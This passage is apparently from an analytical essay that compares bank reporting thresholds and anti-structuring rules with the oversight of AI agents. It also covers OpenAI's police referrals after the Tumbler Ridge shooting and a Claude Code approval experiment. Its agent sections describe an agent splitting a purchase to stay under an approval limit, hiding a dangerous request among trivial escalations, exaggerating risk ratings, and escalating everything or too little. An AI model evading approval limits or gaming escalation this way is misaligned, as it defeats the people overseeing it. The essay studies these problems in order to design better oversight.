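The method relies on estimates of the expected numbers, and a different trend line would give a different answer. People also favour round numbers, which can create a cluster at $10,000 or $75 million even without a rule. An analyst can check for this by looking at the same range before the rule existed, or at a round number with no legal significance. For example, a bank could compare deposits just below $10,000 with deposits just below $20,000.

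Structuring also adds more deposits below the threshold than it removes above it. If a customer splits one deposit of $18,000 into two of $9,000, there is one fewer deposit above the threshold and two more below it. An analyst who counted only the extra deposits below the threshold would overestimate the number of people involved.

You also can't tell from bunching which companies are deliberately staying below the threshold. In the example, 141 companies are just below it, but 96 of them would have been there anyway. An inspector who accused all 141 would be wrong in about two thirds of cases.

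### Lawful deposits that look like structuring

The IRS made a similar mistake with bank customers. A shop may deposit between $8,000 and $9,900 each week because that is what it earns, or go to the bank before its cash reaches $10,000 because its insurance covers only that much on the premises. Both patterns resemble structuring, but neither is evidence of crime.

TIGTA reviewed structuring cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015. During that period, the IRS seized $130.6 million through civil forfeiture, which doesn't require a criminal conviction. Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of deposits to justify taking the money. In most cases they interviewed the owners only afterwards, to find out why they had banked that way and whether they knew about the reporting rule.

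In 231 of the cases TIGTA examined, the money came from a legal source, and the owners lost a total of $17.1 million. Cases with legally sourced money and no tax violation made up 83% of the investigations reviewed, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2017). Only 9.4% involved illegal activity or money from an illegal source. Owners gave realistic explanations for their deposits in 54 investigations, but in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanations.

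Some owners may have split their deposits to avoid paperwork, which is a crime even if they earned every dollar legally. The head of IRS Criminal Investigation made this point in a reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, and denied that his staff had broken the law. TIGTA criticized the IRS for using the ban on avoiding reports mainly against people with no other crime to hide, when the reporting rules exist to detect other crimes.

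In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing forfeiture in structuring cases where the money came from a legal source, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. Congress wrote a similar limit into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019.

Banks continued to report many of these customers. In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators published *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) to clarify what they expect. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, explains that a bank doesn't have to file a SAR merely because a transaction is close to $10,000, but must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a report. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* adds that a senior Treasury official said that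 spending time and money on reporting legitimate businesses for suspected structuring was inefficient and unnecessary.

Under the guidance, banks must still look for deposits split across days or institutions, investigate them, and decide what the customer intended. A bank that worries more about missing a criminal than about reporting an honest shopkeeper may keep filing reports.

### Fixed limits on AI agents

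AI agents often work under limits that resemble the currency transaction report (CTR) threshold, such as caps on spending or on the number of actions, or a severity score above which a person must approve an action. The meaning of any of these limits can change even if the number stays the same.

A spending limit on computing can become looser over time. If the price of running a model falls by 90%, an agent with a $50 limit can do ten times as much work before anyone checks it. A limit on purchases of ordinary goods becomes stricter, as the CTR threshold did, because rising prices push routine purchases above it.

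Fixed limits on how many actions an agent can take without approval tend to become stricter as agents improve. Suppose a company requires approval when an agent changes more than 100 files in one task. Changing that many files may have been unusual when agents made small corrections, but an agent that can rebuild a whole program will exceed the limit during normal work. The reviewer then receives more cases, and a smaller share of them need a human.

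A severity score can change even when the agent's behavior doesn't. If a company escalates actions that score 7 or more out of 10, and a new version of the scoring model rates everything half a point lower, actions that used to score 7.4 will no longer reach a person. The company can detect this by rescoring the same set of past actions after each update, then move the threshold until it separates them as before. For spending limits and action counts, it can set a date for review, as the STREAMLINE Act would for currency transaction reports (CTRs).

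Companies can also use separate thresholds for recording an action and for interrupting it. The best argument for keeping the CTR threshold low is that investigators may need the records later, even if nobody reads them now. Recording every purchase above $1 costs very little, so an agent's software can do that and ask for approval only above $500. Investigators will then have records of the smaller purchases if something goes wrong.

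Complete records also make it easier to detect transactions bunched just below a limit. The Treasury receives no currency transaction report for an ordinary $9,500 deposit, but a company can see every purchase its agents make. It can compare how many purchases fall just below the limit with how many fell in that range before the limit existed. Bunching would be easier to spot with a limit such as $470 instead of $500, because few purchases cluster just below $470 for innocent reasons.

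The company would still need to interpret a cluster of purchases just below the limit. An agent with $470 to spend may look for a cheaper product, which is what the company wants, or it may evade the limit by buying a $900 service in two parts. The company can tell these apart by checking whether several purchases serve the same task. It shouldn't assume that every purchase just below the limit is an evasion, just as the IRS shouldn't have assumed that every $9,000 deposit was one.

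The company can add the two purchases together and ask for approval of the total, whether the agent split them to avoid review or the supplier simply sent two invoices. This gives the company an advantage over the IRS, because punishing a depositor for structuring requires proof of what that person knew and intended. Nobody has a reliable way to establish this for an AI agent, but the company doesn't need to punish the agent. If a customer is behind the purchases and the company might suspend their account, it should ask for an explanation before acting.

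## Why penalties for silence produce too many reports

Banks decide which activity looks suspicious, so a customer cannot avoid a suspicious activity report (SAR) just by keeping a deposit under $10,000. But that decision also depends on the penalties banks face. The US government fines banks for failing to report laundering but not for reporting innocent people. One bank reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, by mistake. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents an economic model of how this one-sided penalty affects how useful the reports are.

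### A bank, a signal and a fine

The model follows a single transaction through five steps.

1. The transaction is laundering with probability α, and otherwise legal.
2. The bank can pay a cost m to monitor it. Monitoring produces a signal, high or low, which is right with probability δ.
3. If the bank has monitored the transaction, it can file a report at a cost c.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal behind it, and decides how hard to investigate.
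5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Of 10,000 transactions, 100 are laundering, and 90 of those give a high signal. So do 990 of the 9,900 legal ones. If the bank reports only high signals, it files 1,080 reports, and the chance that a reported transaction is laundering is

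$$\frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha\delta+(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)}=\frac{90}{1{,}080}\approx 8.3\%$$

The other 8,920 transactions include 10 cases of laundering, or 0.11%. A reported transaction is therefore about 74 times as likely to be laundering as an unreported one. If the bank reports all 10,000, a reported transaction is 1% likely to be laundering, which the government already knew, so the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

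Suppose that without useful reports, the government finds it worthwhile to investigate hard enough to uncover 6 of the 100 laundering cases. The model predicts the government would uncover 45 with selective reports. Part of the gain comes from extra spending, since better leads make investigation more worthwhile. On an unchanged budget, the government would uncover about 16.

### What the bank does as fines rise

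The bank compares the cost of reporting with the expected penalty for a missed case (the fine multiplied by the chance that the government finds the case without a report). The table shows the bank's average cost per transaction under each policy, assuming that monitoring costs $5 a transaction and a report costs $50.

| Expected penalty for a missed case | No monitoring | Selective reporting | Reporting everything |
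|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | **$5.00** | $10.90 | $55.00 |
| $10,000 | $100.00 | **$20.40** | $55.00 |
| $100,000 | $1,000.00 | $110.40 | **$55.00** |

When the expected penalty is small, the bank saves money by not monitoring. Above about $1,160, it saves money by monitoring and reporting the high signals. Above $44,600, it reports low signals too, because a 0.11% chance of the penalty costs more than a $50 report. Prosecutions therefore rise as fines increase, then fall back to their starting level.

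If the government discovers 5% of unreported cases, a fine above about $892,000 makes the bank report everything. If the government starts to discover 10%, that limit falls to $446,000, so a fine of $600,000 that used to produce selective reports now makes the bank report everything. Takáts concludes that when laundering becomes more harmful, the government has reason to investigate harder and should therefore lower the fines.

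### Moderate fines and a charge for each report

The obvious remedy is to set fines between the two limits. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that have reported well.

Moderate fines work only if there is a range of fines between the two limits. A fine has to be high enough to make the bank monitor and low enough that it doesn't report everything. Both are possible only if

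$$m\le\frac{(1-\alpha)(2\delta-1)}{1-\delta}\,c$$

With the same 1% and 90%, a fine can make the bank selective only if monitoring costs at most 7.92 times as much as filing a report. At $50 a report, the limit is $396, so monitoring at $5 is well within it. But if software cuts the cost of a report to 50 cents, the limit drops to $3.96, which is less than monitoring costs. As the fine rises, the bank then goes straight from not monitoring to reporting everything.

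The second remedy is to charge the bank for each report, which raises c. A $50 charge would make selective reporting possible again in this example. The charge is also justified because every weak report makes the others less informative, and that harm doesn't fall on the bank that files it. To avoid burdening banks as a whole, the government could return the money to the industry, although banks that file many reports would still pay more than they got back.

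### What US filings show

Takáts compared the model with US figures. FinCEN's penalties for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These figures fit the model, but they cover only a few years, and the attacks of September 2001 changed the priorities of both banks and prosecutors.

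Filing has grown sharply since then. Banks and credit unions filed 163,000 SARs in 2000, according to a GAO figure that Unger and van Waarden cite in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (2009). They filed 2.6 million in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Institutions of all types filed 4.7 million that year. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. It also lists more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties for fiscal 2025.

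Few investigations begin with these reports. About 10.4% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch opened in fiscal 2025 started from a SAR. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates that the branch opened 2,631 investigations in all, which would mean that about 275 began with a SAR, or one for every 17,500 SARs filed. Anthony argues that the reports mostly help when the authorities already suspect someone, and that investigators should then have to get a warrant.

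The ratio leaves out every other agency. FinCEN links 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime, and 15.1% of its active investigations of international terrorism, to a suspicious activity report (SAR) or a currency transaction report, but it doesn't say how many began with one. The IRS takes part in teams that review SARs in 94 federal court districts and assign leads to agencies. Those teams seized $385.4 million in assets over three years.

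These figures are consistent with defensive over-reporting but don't prove it. Filings could also have grown because fraud increased or detection software improved, and a shortage of investigators would keep the number of new cases low even if the reports were good. A proper test would track how the share of SARs that describe real crimes changes as penalties change. Two Italian studies come closer to doing this.

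### Inspections and reforms in Italy

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, when supervisors inspected 325 of them. The researchers measured how each inspected bank's reports changed from the quarter before its first inspection to the quarter after, and compared this with the change at uninspected banks. They gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region and past reporting.

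Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports than they otherwise would have. Reports that Italy's financial intelligence unit rated as high risk rose by 1.7 a quarter, and those it rated as low risk rose by 1.6. The share of high-risk reports did not change by a statistically significant amount. If the banks had simply been reporting indiscriminately, most of the extra reports would have been poor ones. Nearly all of the increase came from banks that supervisors disciplined after the inspection, with anything from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

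Gara and colleagues work for the Bank of Italy and the intelligence unit, which carried out the inspections. The unit's ratings are its own judgement of risk, so they don't show which reports led to convictions. Supervisors also didn't choose banks at random. Still, the result is good evidence that pressure doesn't always lower the quality of reports.

It is also compatible with Takáts's model. In half of the quarterly records, the bank had filed at most two reports. Many banks may therefore have been doing too little, and when banks do too little, the model predicts that more pressure will produce useful reports. An inspector can also check whether a bank examines its customers' transactions properly, which a fine for missed cases cannot do.

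A later study, *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), found more signs of over-reporting. It covered Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, after a reform asked banks to rely less on standard criteria and more on what they knew about their customers. The researchers estimated that banks required less evidence each year before filing a report. They also collected national figures on what happened to the reports.

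| Year | Reports from financial institutions not analysed | Analysed reports dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 2009 | 12.4% | 20.7% |
| 2010 | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| 2011 | 37.4% | 4.0% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 5.4% |

Dismissals nearly tripled in the first year of the reform, and by 2011 more than a third of reports were going unanalysed. Both figures then fell to or below their earlier levels, even though banks were filing more reports than ever. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute both declines to a new computer system at the intelligence unit. If they are right, the unit made up for some of the banks' over-reporting.

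The evidence that banks lowered their bar for reporting is weaker than it looks. The researchers calculated the bar from the number of reports relative to crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking, so a rise in reports lowers it almost by definition. They had no data on misses, and inferred from their own model that misses fell. The paper's text also contradicts its regression table on whether a lower bar went with more laundering or less. The temporary jump in dismissals is the best sign that banks over-reported, but it may partly reflect banks learning a new procedure.

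### The Dutch exception

Dutch banks reported fewer transactions after they gained discretion. Unger and van Waarden compared Dutch and US reporting before and after both countries moved from fixed rules towards judgement. In 2005, the Netherlands introduced a new list of reporting criteria, which included any transaction that a bank had reason to connect with money laundering. Reports excluding those on money transfers fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

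Dutch penalties for failing to report were small. The maximum fine was €150,000, and prosecutors settled most cases for between €175 and €11,250, while several banks in the US had paid $24 million or more. Dutch authorities had also worked out the new criteria with the banks' trade association. In 2007 the Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports suspicious on closer inspection. Unger and van Waarden think this supports Takáts's advice to lower fines, though they doubt that the US could follow it, because heavy penalties and lawsuits are common throughout its legal system.

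Several other changes could explain the Dutch figures. The new list also raised the cash threshold for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have cut reports regardless of the fines. The total number of reports rose to 214,040 in 2007 because two large money transfer companies had come under the reporting duty. Money laundering became a separate offence in Dutch law only in 2001, so convictions were likely to grow as the first cases reached court. The intelligence unit also checked reports against police, tax and social security records, so the 48% partly reflects its own work.

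The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the Italian inspection study, which had a control group. Later Dutch experience fits the model in the other direction. O'Donoghue (2025) reports in *Dutch Finance Minister says AML rules have 'gone too far'* that the minister, Eelco Heinen, told parliament that banks and regulators had become too cautious after large settlements with prosecutors. Heinen wanted banks to ease their checks on low-risk customers.

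### When AI developers answer only for misses

The reporting model applies to an AI system if checking a case corresponds to monitoring and escalating it corresponds to filing a report. Training can penalise the AI for a miss, a customer can blame the developer, and a manager can blame the employee who operates the system. If the AI, the developer and the employee lose nothing from a false alarm, they all do best by escalating whenever a miss is possible. Developers have a further reason to make a product ask before every command, since they can then point out that the user approved whatever went wrong.

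The problem may be worse for an AI agent than for a bank. An escalation costs the agent almost nothing unless its developer attaches a cost to it, and the model predicts that selective reporting breaks down when reports are cheap. An agent can also escalate without checking, whereas Takáts assumes that a bank has to monitor a transaction before it can report it. If we allow escalation without checking, the condition for selective reporting becomes

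$$m\le(1-\alpha)(2\delta-1)\,c$$

With 1% and 90%, the limit on the cost of a check falls from 7.92 times the cost of an escalation to 0.79 times. If each escalation costs the agent the equivalent of $5, the agent does better to escalate everything unread unless a check costs less than $3.96.

No experiment on AI agents has tested this prediction directly, but two earlier results are consistent with it. When Turan counted a miss as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. Two of the eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested escalated most of their decisions even when the evidence suggested the models would be right. But agents at work often consult humans too rarely, so a developer may first need to penalise misses more heavily, as supervisors did with Italian banks that rarely reported.

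### Scoring false alarms

The closest equivalent to a reporting charge is to subtract points in training for each unnecessary escalation. Suppose the model loses 5 points for a false alarm and 100 for a miss. If p is the chance that a case needs a human, the model should escalate when 100p exceeds 5(1 − p), which means p is above about 4.8%. Trinh and colleagues included a penalty of this kind in the training that improved a model's questions in their experiment.

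If the penalty for a false alarm is too high, the model will withhold useful warnings. At 50 points, it should escalate only when p is above 33%, so it would allow an action with a 20% chance of disaster. Someone tired of interruptions might well set the penalty that high, because nearly all escalations close to the 4.8% threshold will turn out to be unnecessary.

Hidden misses weaken the penalty for silence. Reviewers see every false alarm but may learn of only a few misses. If one miss in 20 is discovered, a 100-point penalty averages only 5 points per miss. If a false alarm also carries a 5-point penalty, the model should stay silent unless the probability that a case needs human review is above 50%. The developer can correct for this by raising the penalty for each discovered miss to 2,000 points, but that requires estimating what share of misses stay hidden. An overestimate leads to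 too many escalations, and an underestimate leads to too few.

People who operate AI systems also respond to blame. A company could adapt Takáts's safe harbour by promising not to punish an employee for a miss if they followed a tested procedure. The employee would then have less reason to escalate everything, but also less reason to report a danger the procedure doesn't cover. The promise should therefore not protect someone who noticed a problem and ignored it.

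### Limiting the number of escalations

A company can instead give each agent a budget, such as ten escalations a day. The agent then has to choose its most important cases, even without a precise penalty. A budget also stops an agent from hiding one dangerous request among hundreds of trivial ones. Unger and van Waarden describe a similar risk with banks, which could protect their customers by flooding the government with reports.

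An agent with an escalation budget can run out while cases still need a human. If such cases arrive independently at an average of five a day, more than ten will arrive on about five days a year, so a daily budget of ten would run out on those days even if the agent never wasted an escalation. In practice, dangerous cases often come together, for example when a faulty update affects many customers at once. The agent may also use up its budget in the morning, or save it for an emergency that never comes.

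A penalty that rises with the number of escalations avoids a complete cut-off. The agent might lose 5 points for each of the first ten escalations and 20 for each later one, so it could still send a serious warning at the end of a day with many escalations. Escalations for acts on the "always ask" list should not count towards the budget, or an agent that had used it up would have to choose between breaking the rule and stopping work.

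### Grading the reasons

Takáts's result depends on the government seeing only whether a report exists. If it could also see the signal, it could sort the strong cases from the weak ones even when the bank reported everything. An AI agent can attach a probability and its evidence to each escalation, and software can log what the agent knew at the time. Reviewers can then grade the decision on that information instead of on the outcome. A warning about a 10% chance of losing a database would get a good grade even though nine in ten such warnings are not followed by a loss.

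After an inspection, the share of reports that Italian banks themselves rated as high risk rose by about seven percentage points, while the intelligence unit's ratings showed no clear change. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have improved and sincerely seen more risk, or that they only wanted to look more diligent. An agent could likewise learn to exaggerate risk, which a company can detect by comparing the agent's risk ratings with what reviewers find.

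Grading can also discourage warnings that are hard to explain. An agent may notice something odd about a payment without being able to point to a rule or fact, and a grader may prefer a fluent argument about a minor risk. Grades should therefore affect training but never determine whether a case reaches a reviewer. Graders also need to check some cases the agent did not escalate, since otherwise it could earn perfect grades by raising only the most obvious problems.

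Whichever remedy a company uses, it can change the penalties in small steps and, after each one, count the additional escalations and how many of them needed a human. Suppose a heavier penalty for misses raises escalations from 50 to 100 a day, and the number that needed a human rises from 10 to 20. Precision is still 20%, much as the quality of reports held steady in Italy, and reviewers are finding real problems among the extra cases. If the next increase raises escalations to 500 but only one more of them needs a human, the company spends $2,000 a day on 400 extra reviews, at $5 each, to catch that one case.

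## When AI companies report dangerous users to the police

OpenAI reports some ChatGPT users to the police under a standard it wrote, whereas banks report customers because the law requires it. Software flags a conversation, and human reviewers decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or tell the police. A wrong decision can leave an attacker free to act, or send officers to the home of someone who was only venting.

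### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI disclosed the practice in August 2025, in a short passage of a long post about users in distress, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). When it detected a user planning to harm others, it sent the conversation to a small team that could ban accounts. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It did not refer users at risk of harming themselves, to respect their privacy.

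A later post, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), describes the process in more detail.

1. Automated tools look for signs of harmful activity. They include classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked terms.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
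3. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI has one threshold for banning a user and a higher one for referring them to the police. A ban, unlike a police visit, can be reversed on appeal. Users who meet only the lower threshold lose their accounts, and usually nobody outside OpenAI hears about it.

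### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required.

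The conversations described violent scenarios, and employees discussed whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. So the automated trigger did send the case to people, who decided that it did not meet the standard for a referral.

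OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. When the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that the shooter had a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. Banned users learn that the company has noticed them, which gives them a reason to hide. If a dangerous user opens a new account and the company doesn't recognise it, the company knows less about that user than it did before the ban.

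O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the case to qualify, and OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company found it today. The people who made that judgement knew how the case had ended. A fairer test would give reviewers the original file among many similar ones, without telling them which user went on to kill.

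O'Leary says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, which means before the attack. She doesn't mention OpenAI rechecking accounts it had already banned. A company that lowers its threshold should review recent cases that narrowly missed the old one, since some of those users may still be dangerous.

The revised standard still requires an "imminent" risk. Reviewers could apply it correctly and pass over someone who is slowly working towards violence and may attack in eight months.

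Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers misapplied the standard or the standard was wrong, because the conversations are not public. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province has sued the company in California for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Even with the full record, nobody could be sure that a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

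### What happened after two referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Two cases from earlier in the year show how differently referrals can turn out.

In March, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded details of his plan. OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He had named a victim and a date, so his case would probably have met even the stricter standard.

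The other case concerns a Brazilian farmer who wrote to ChatGPT for nearly two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking other people. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that police arrested him on 19 June, three days after the case reached the state force. The police believed he planned to kill the boy before the 20th. At his property they found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances.

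Police said everything OpenAI had told them proved accurate. The farmer's lawyer said his client had been talking nonsense to a chatbot. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, and by mid-September prosecutors had not charged him. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for things he would never have done, so the arrest alone does not show that the referral was a success.

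The tip included the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to a translation of the BBC's report in InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026). Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that a court would need the whole exchange to see whether the chatbot had steered the conversation. OpenAI did not explain why it had left the replies out.

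### Millions of tips about child abuse

Reports of child sexual abuse material show what can happen when companies send far more tips. US law requires companies that become aware of such material on their services to report it to the CyberTipline, a clearing house run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 21.3 million reports for the year, more than 99% of them from companies. NCMEC marked about 53,000, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. It classed more than 18.8 million as referrals, meaning the company had supplied enough information for the police to act on. It classed more than 4.5 million as informational, because they lacked detail or contained images that people had already reported many times. These two figures add up to more than the total, so they don't give an exact share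 of usable tips. They also don't show whether the police opened a case.

More than 10% of the companies' reports had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place, so it could not send them to a local police force. This was true of more than half the reports from each of 12 companies, including Character Technologies and xAI, which both run chatbots.

The most extreme example came from Amazon's AI division, which sent more than 1.1 million reports after scanning data meant for training AI models. NCMEC told Senator Chuck Grassley that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable", according to The Washington Times (2026). Finding an image in a training dataset doesn't reveal who made it or who the child is. The dating app Grindr included a usable location in only 4% of its 111,000 reports, according to TechNadu's *8 Tech Giants' CSAM Reporting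 Deficiencies Investigated Following NCMEC Documented Findings*. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC complained that companies advertise how many reports they file while millions of those reports lack basic information and waste police time.

Grassley wrote to eight companies in April 2026. They replied by 1 June, defending their work and promising better reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Amazon, TikTok Send Youth Online Safety Reports to Senate* (2026). Fernández, xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote that the company had "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and would work with NCMEC. NCMEC later said that all eight had significantly improved and were sending more tips that police could use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big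 Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

NCMEC had already seen better reports from Amazon, Grindr and xAI in the first months of the year, so the Senate inquiry may not be the only reason they improved. But the improvement came after NCMEC, which receives the companies' tips, told them and then the public what was missing. Police forces could similarly tell OpenAI which referrals they could use and what information they had to ask for afterwards.

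OpenAI sends reports through both channels. It filed 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The quarterly figure is roughly 300 times the number of violence referrals it announced for the third quarter. An abuse image is usually illegal in itself and software can match it to known images, but a person has to read a violent sentence in context because it may be fiction, anger or a plan. Because OpenAI makes only a few hundred violence referrals a quarter, it has less excuse than Amazon for sending the police an incomplete file.

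### The case for reporting more users, and for reporting fewer

People who want a lower threshold can argue that the company sees only a conversation, while the police may know that the user owns guns or has threatened a neighbour. A weak sign can become a strong one when someone combines it with other records. The harms are also very unequal. Suppose people would accept N needless police contacts to prevent one deadly attack, and a referral prevents a planned attack with probability s. If p is the chance that the user will attack, OpenAI should refer the case when

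$$p\,s\,N > 1-p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{1}{1+sN}$$

If N is 200 and the police would stop half of the attacks they heard about, the threshold is about 1%. A standard of "imminent and credible" risk probably requires much more than that.

The best reply is that nobody can recognise a 1% risk from a conversation. Very few people who write about violence go on to kill anyone. If the true risk in a group of borderline cases is 0.01%, police would contact about 20,000 people for each attack they prevented, a hundred times as many as in the example. Some of those contacts would do serious harm, especially if officers confronted someone in a mental health crisis or the user lived under an abusive police force. Fernandes warns that police could end up investigating anyone whose words an AI system interpreted as a threat.

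A low threshold could also make the system worse at finding dangerous people. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before telling anyone else. If users expect to be reported to the police, some will keep quiet, losing a chance to get help and depriving OpenAI of the warning. No one knows how many people would stay silent. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that users were furious about the August 2025 disclosure, but anger online doesn't show that people changed what they typed.

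Public pressure mostly pushes OpenAI to lower its threshold for reporting users. The Tumbler Ridge victims are known by name, their families are grieving, and a government is suing on the province's behalf, while people who receive a needless police visit are scattered and may never learn what caused it. OpenAI therefore has a reason to over-report, much like a bank that is fined only for failing to report. The old criteria may well have been too strict, so the looser ones aren't necessarily a mistake, but OpenAI should look for wrongful referrals as actively as others will look for cases it failed to report.

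Milder responses can make the decision whether to call the police less consequential. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI might pause the account if this kept happening, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May, that lets adults name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to need support. This could help someone in distress without involving the police, but a person planning an attack is unlikely to sign up for it.

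### The numbers OpenAI has not published

The figure of 200 referrals doesn't show whether the threshold is too high or too low. Suppose that 100 of them concerned people who would otherwise have hurt someone. OpenAI would have caught 83% of such people if it failed to refer 20 others, but only 10% if it failed to refer 900.

OpenAI's October announcement gave no breakdown of the referrals and no figure for any earlier quarter. The missing numbers would answer different questions.

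| Missing number | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Conversations flagged and reviewed | How much reviewers have to read to find one case worth referring |
| Users banned for violence but not referred | How many people fall between the two thresholds, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did |
| Referrals before and after the criteria changed | How far the threshold moved in practice |
| Referrals by country and police agency | Which users face the greatest risk from police contact |
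| Charges, welfare checks and cases police dropped | How often a referral was useful, and how often it was needless |
| Attacks by users whom OpenAI had flagged or never noticed | How many cases the system missed, and at which stage |

OpenAI could publish the first four from its own records. It would need help from the police for the other two, and even then the outcomes would be hard to interpret. If officers visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user may never have planned one.

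The change in criteria offers the best opportunity to learn where the threshold should be. OpenAI could separate the referrals that met the old standard from those that only the new one allows, and ask the police what they found in each group. The old threshold was too high if the extra referrals often led to weapons or specific plans, and the new one may be too low if almost all of them involved people who posed no danger.

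OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing bans or referrals by country, and that it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful.

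## What a heavy caseload does to human reviewers

OpenAI's reviewers can take a difficult conversation to an expert, but a developer using a coding agent has to judge its requests alone, in the middle of other work. The agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and nearly every request is harmless. A reviewer's error rate depends on how many requests they have just seen, how rare dangerous ones are, and what the screen shows, although the threshold formulas treated it as fixed.

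### One dangerous command in each session

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran before replacing most approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automatic check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

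Testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automatic check, a model that reads each proposed command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to fill in this table:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

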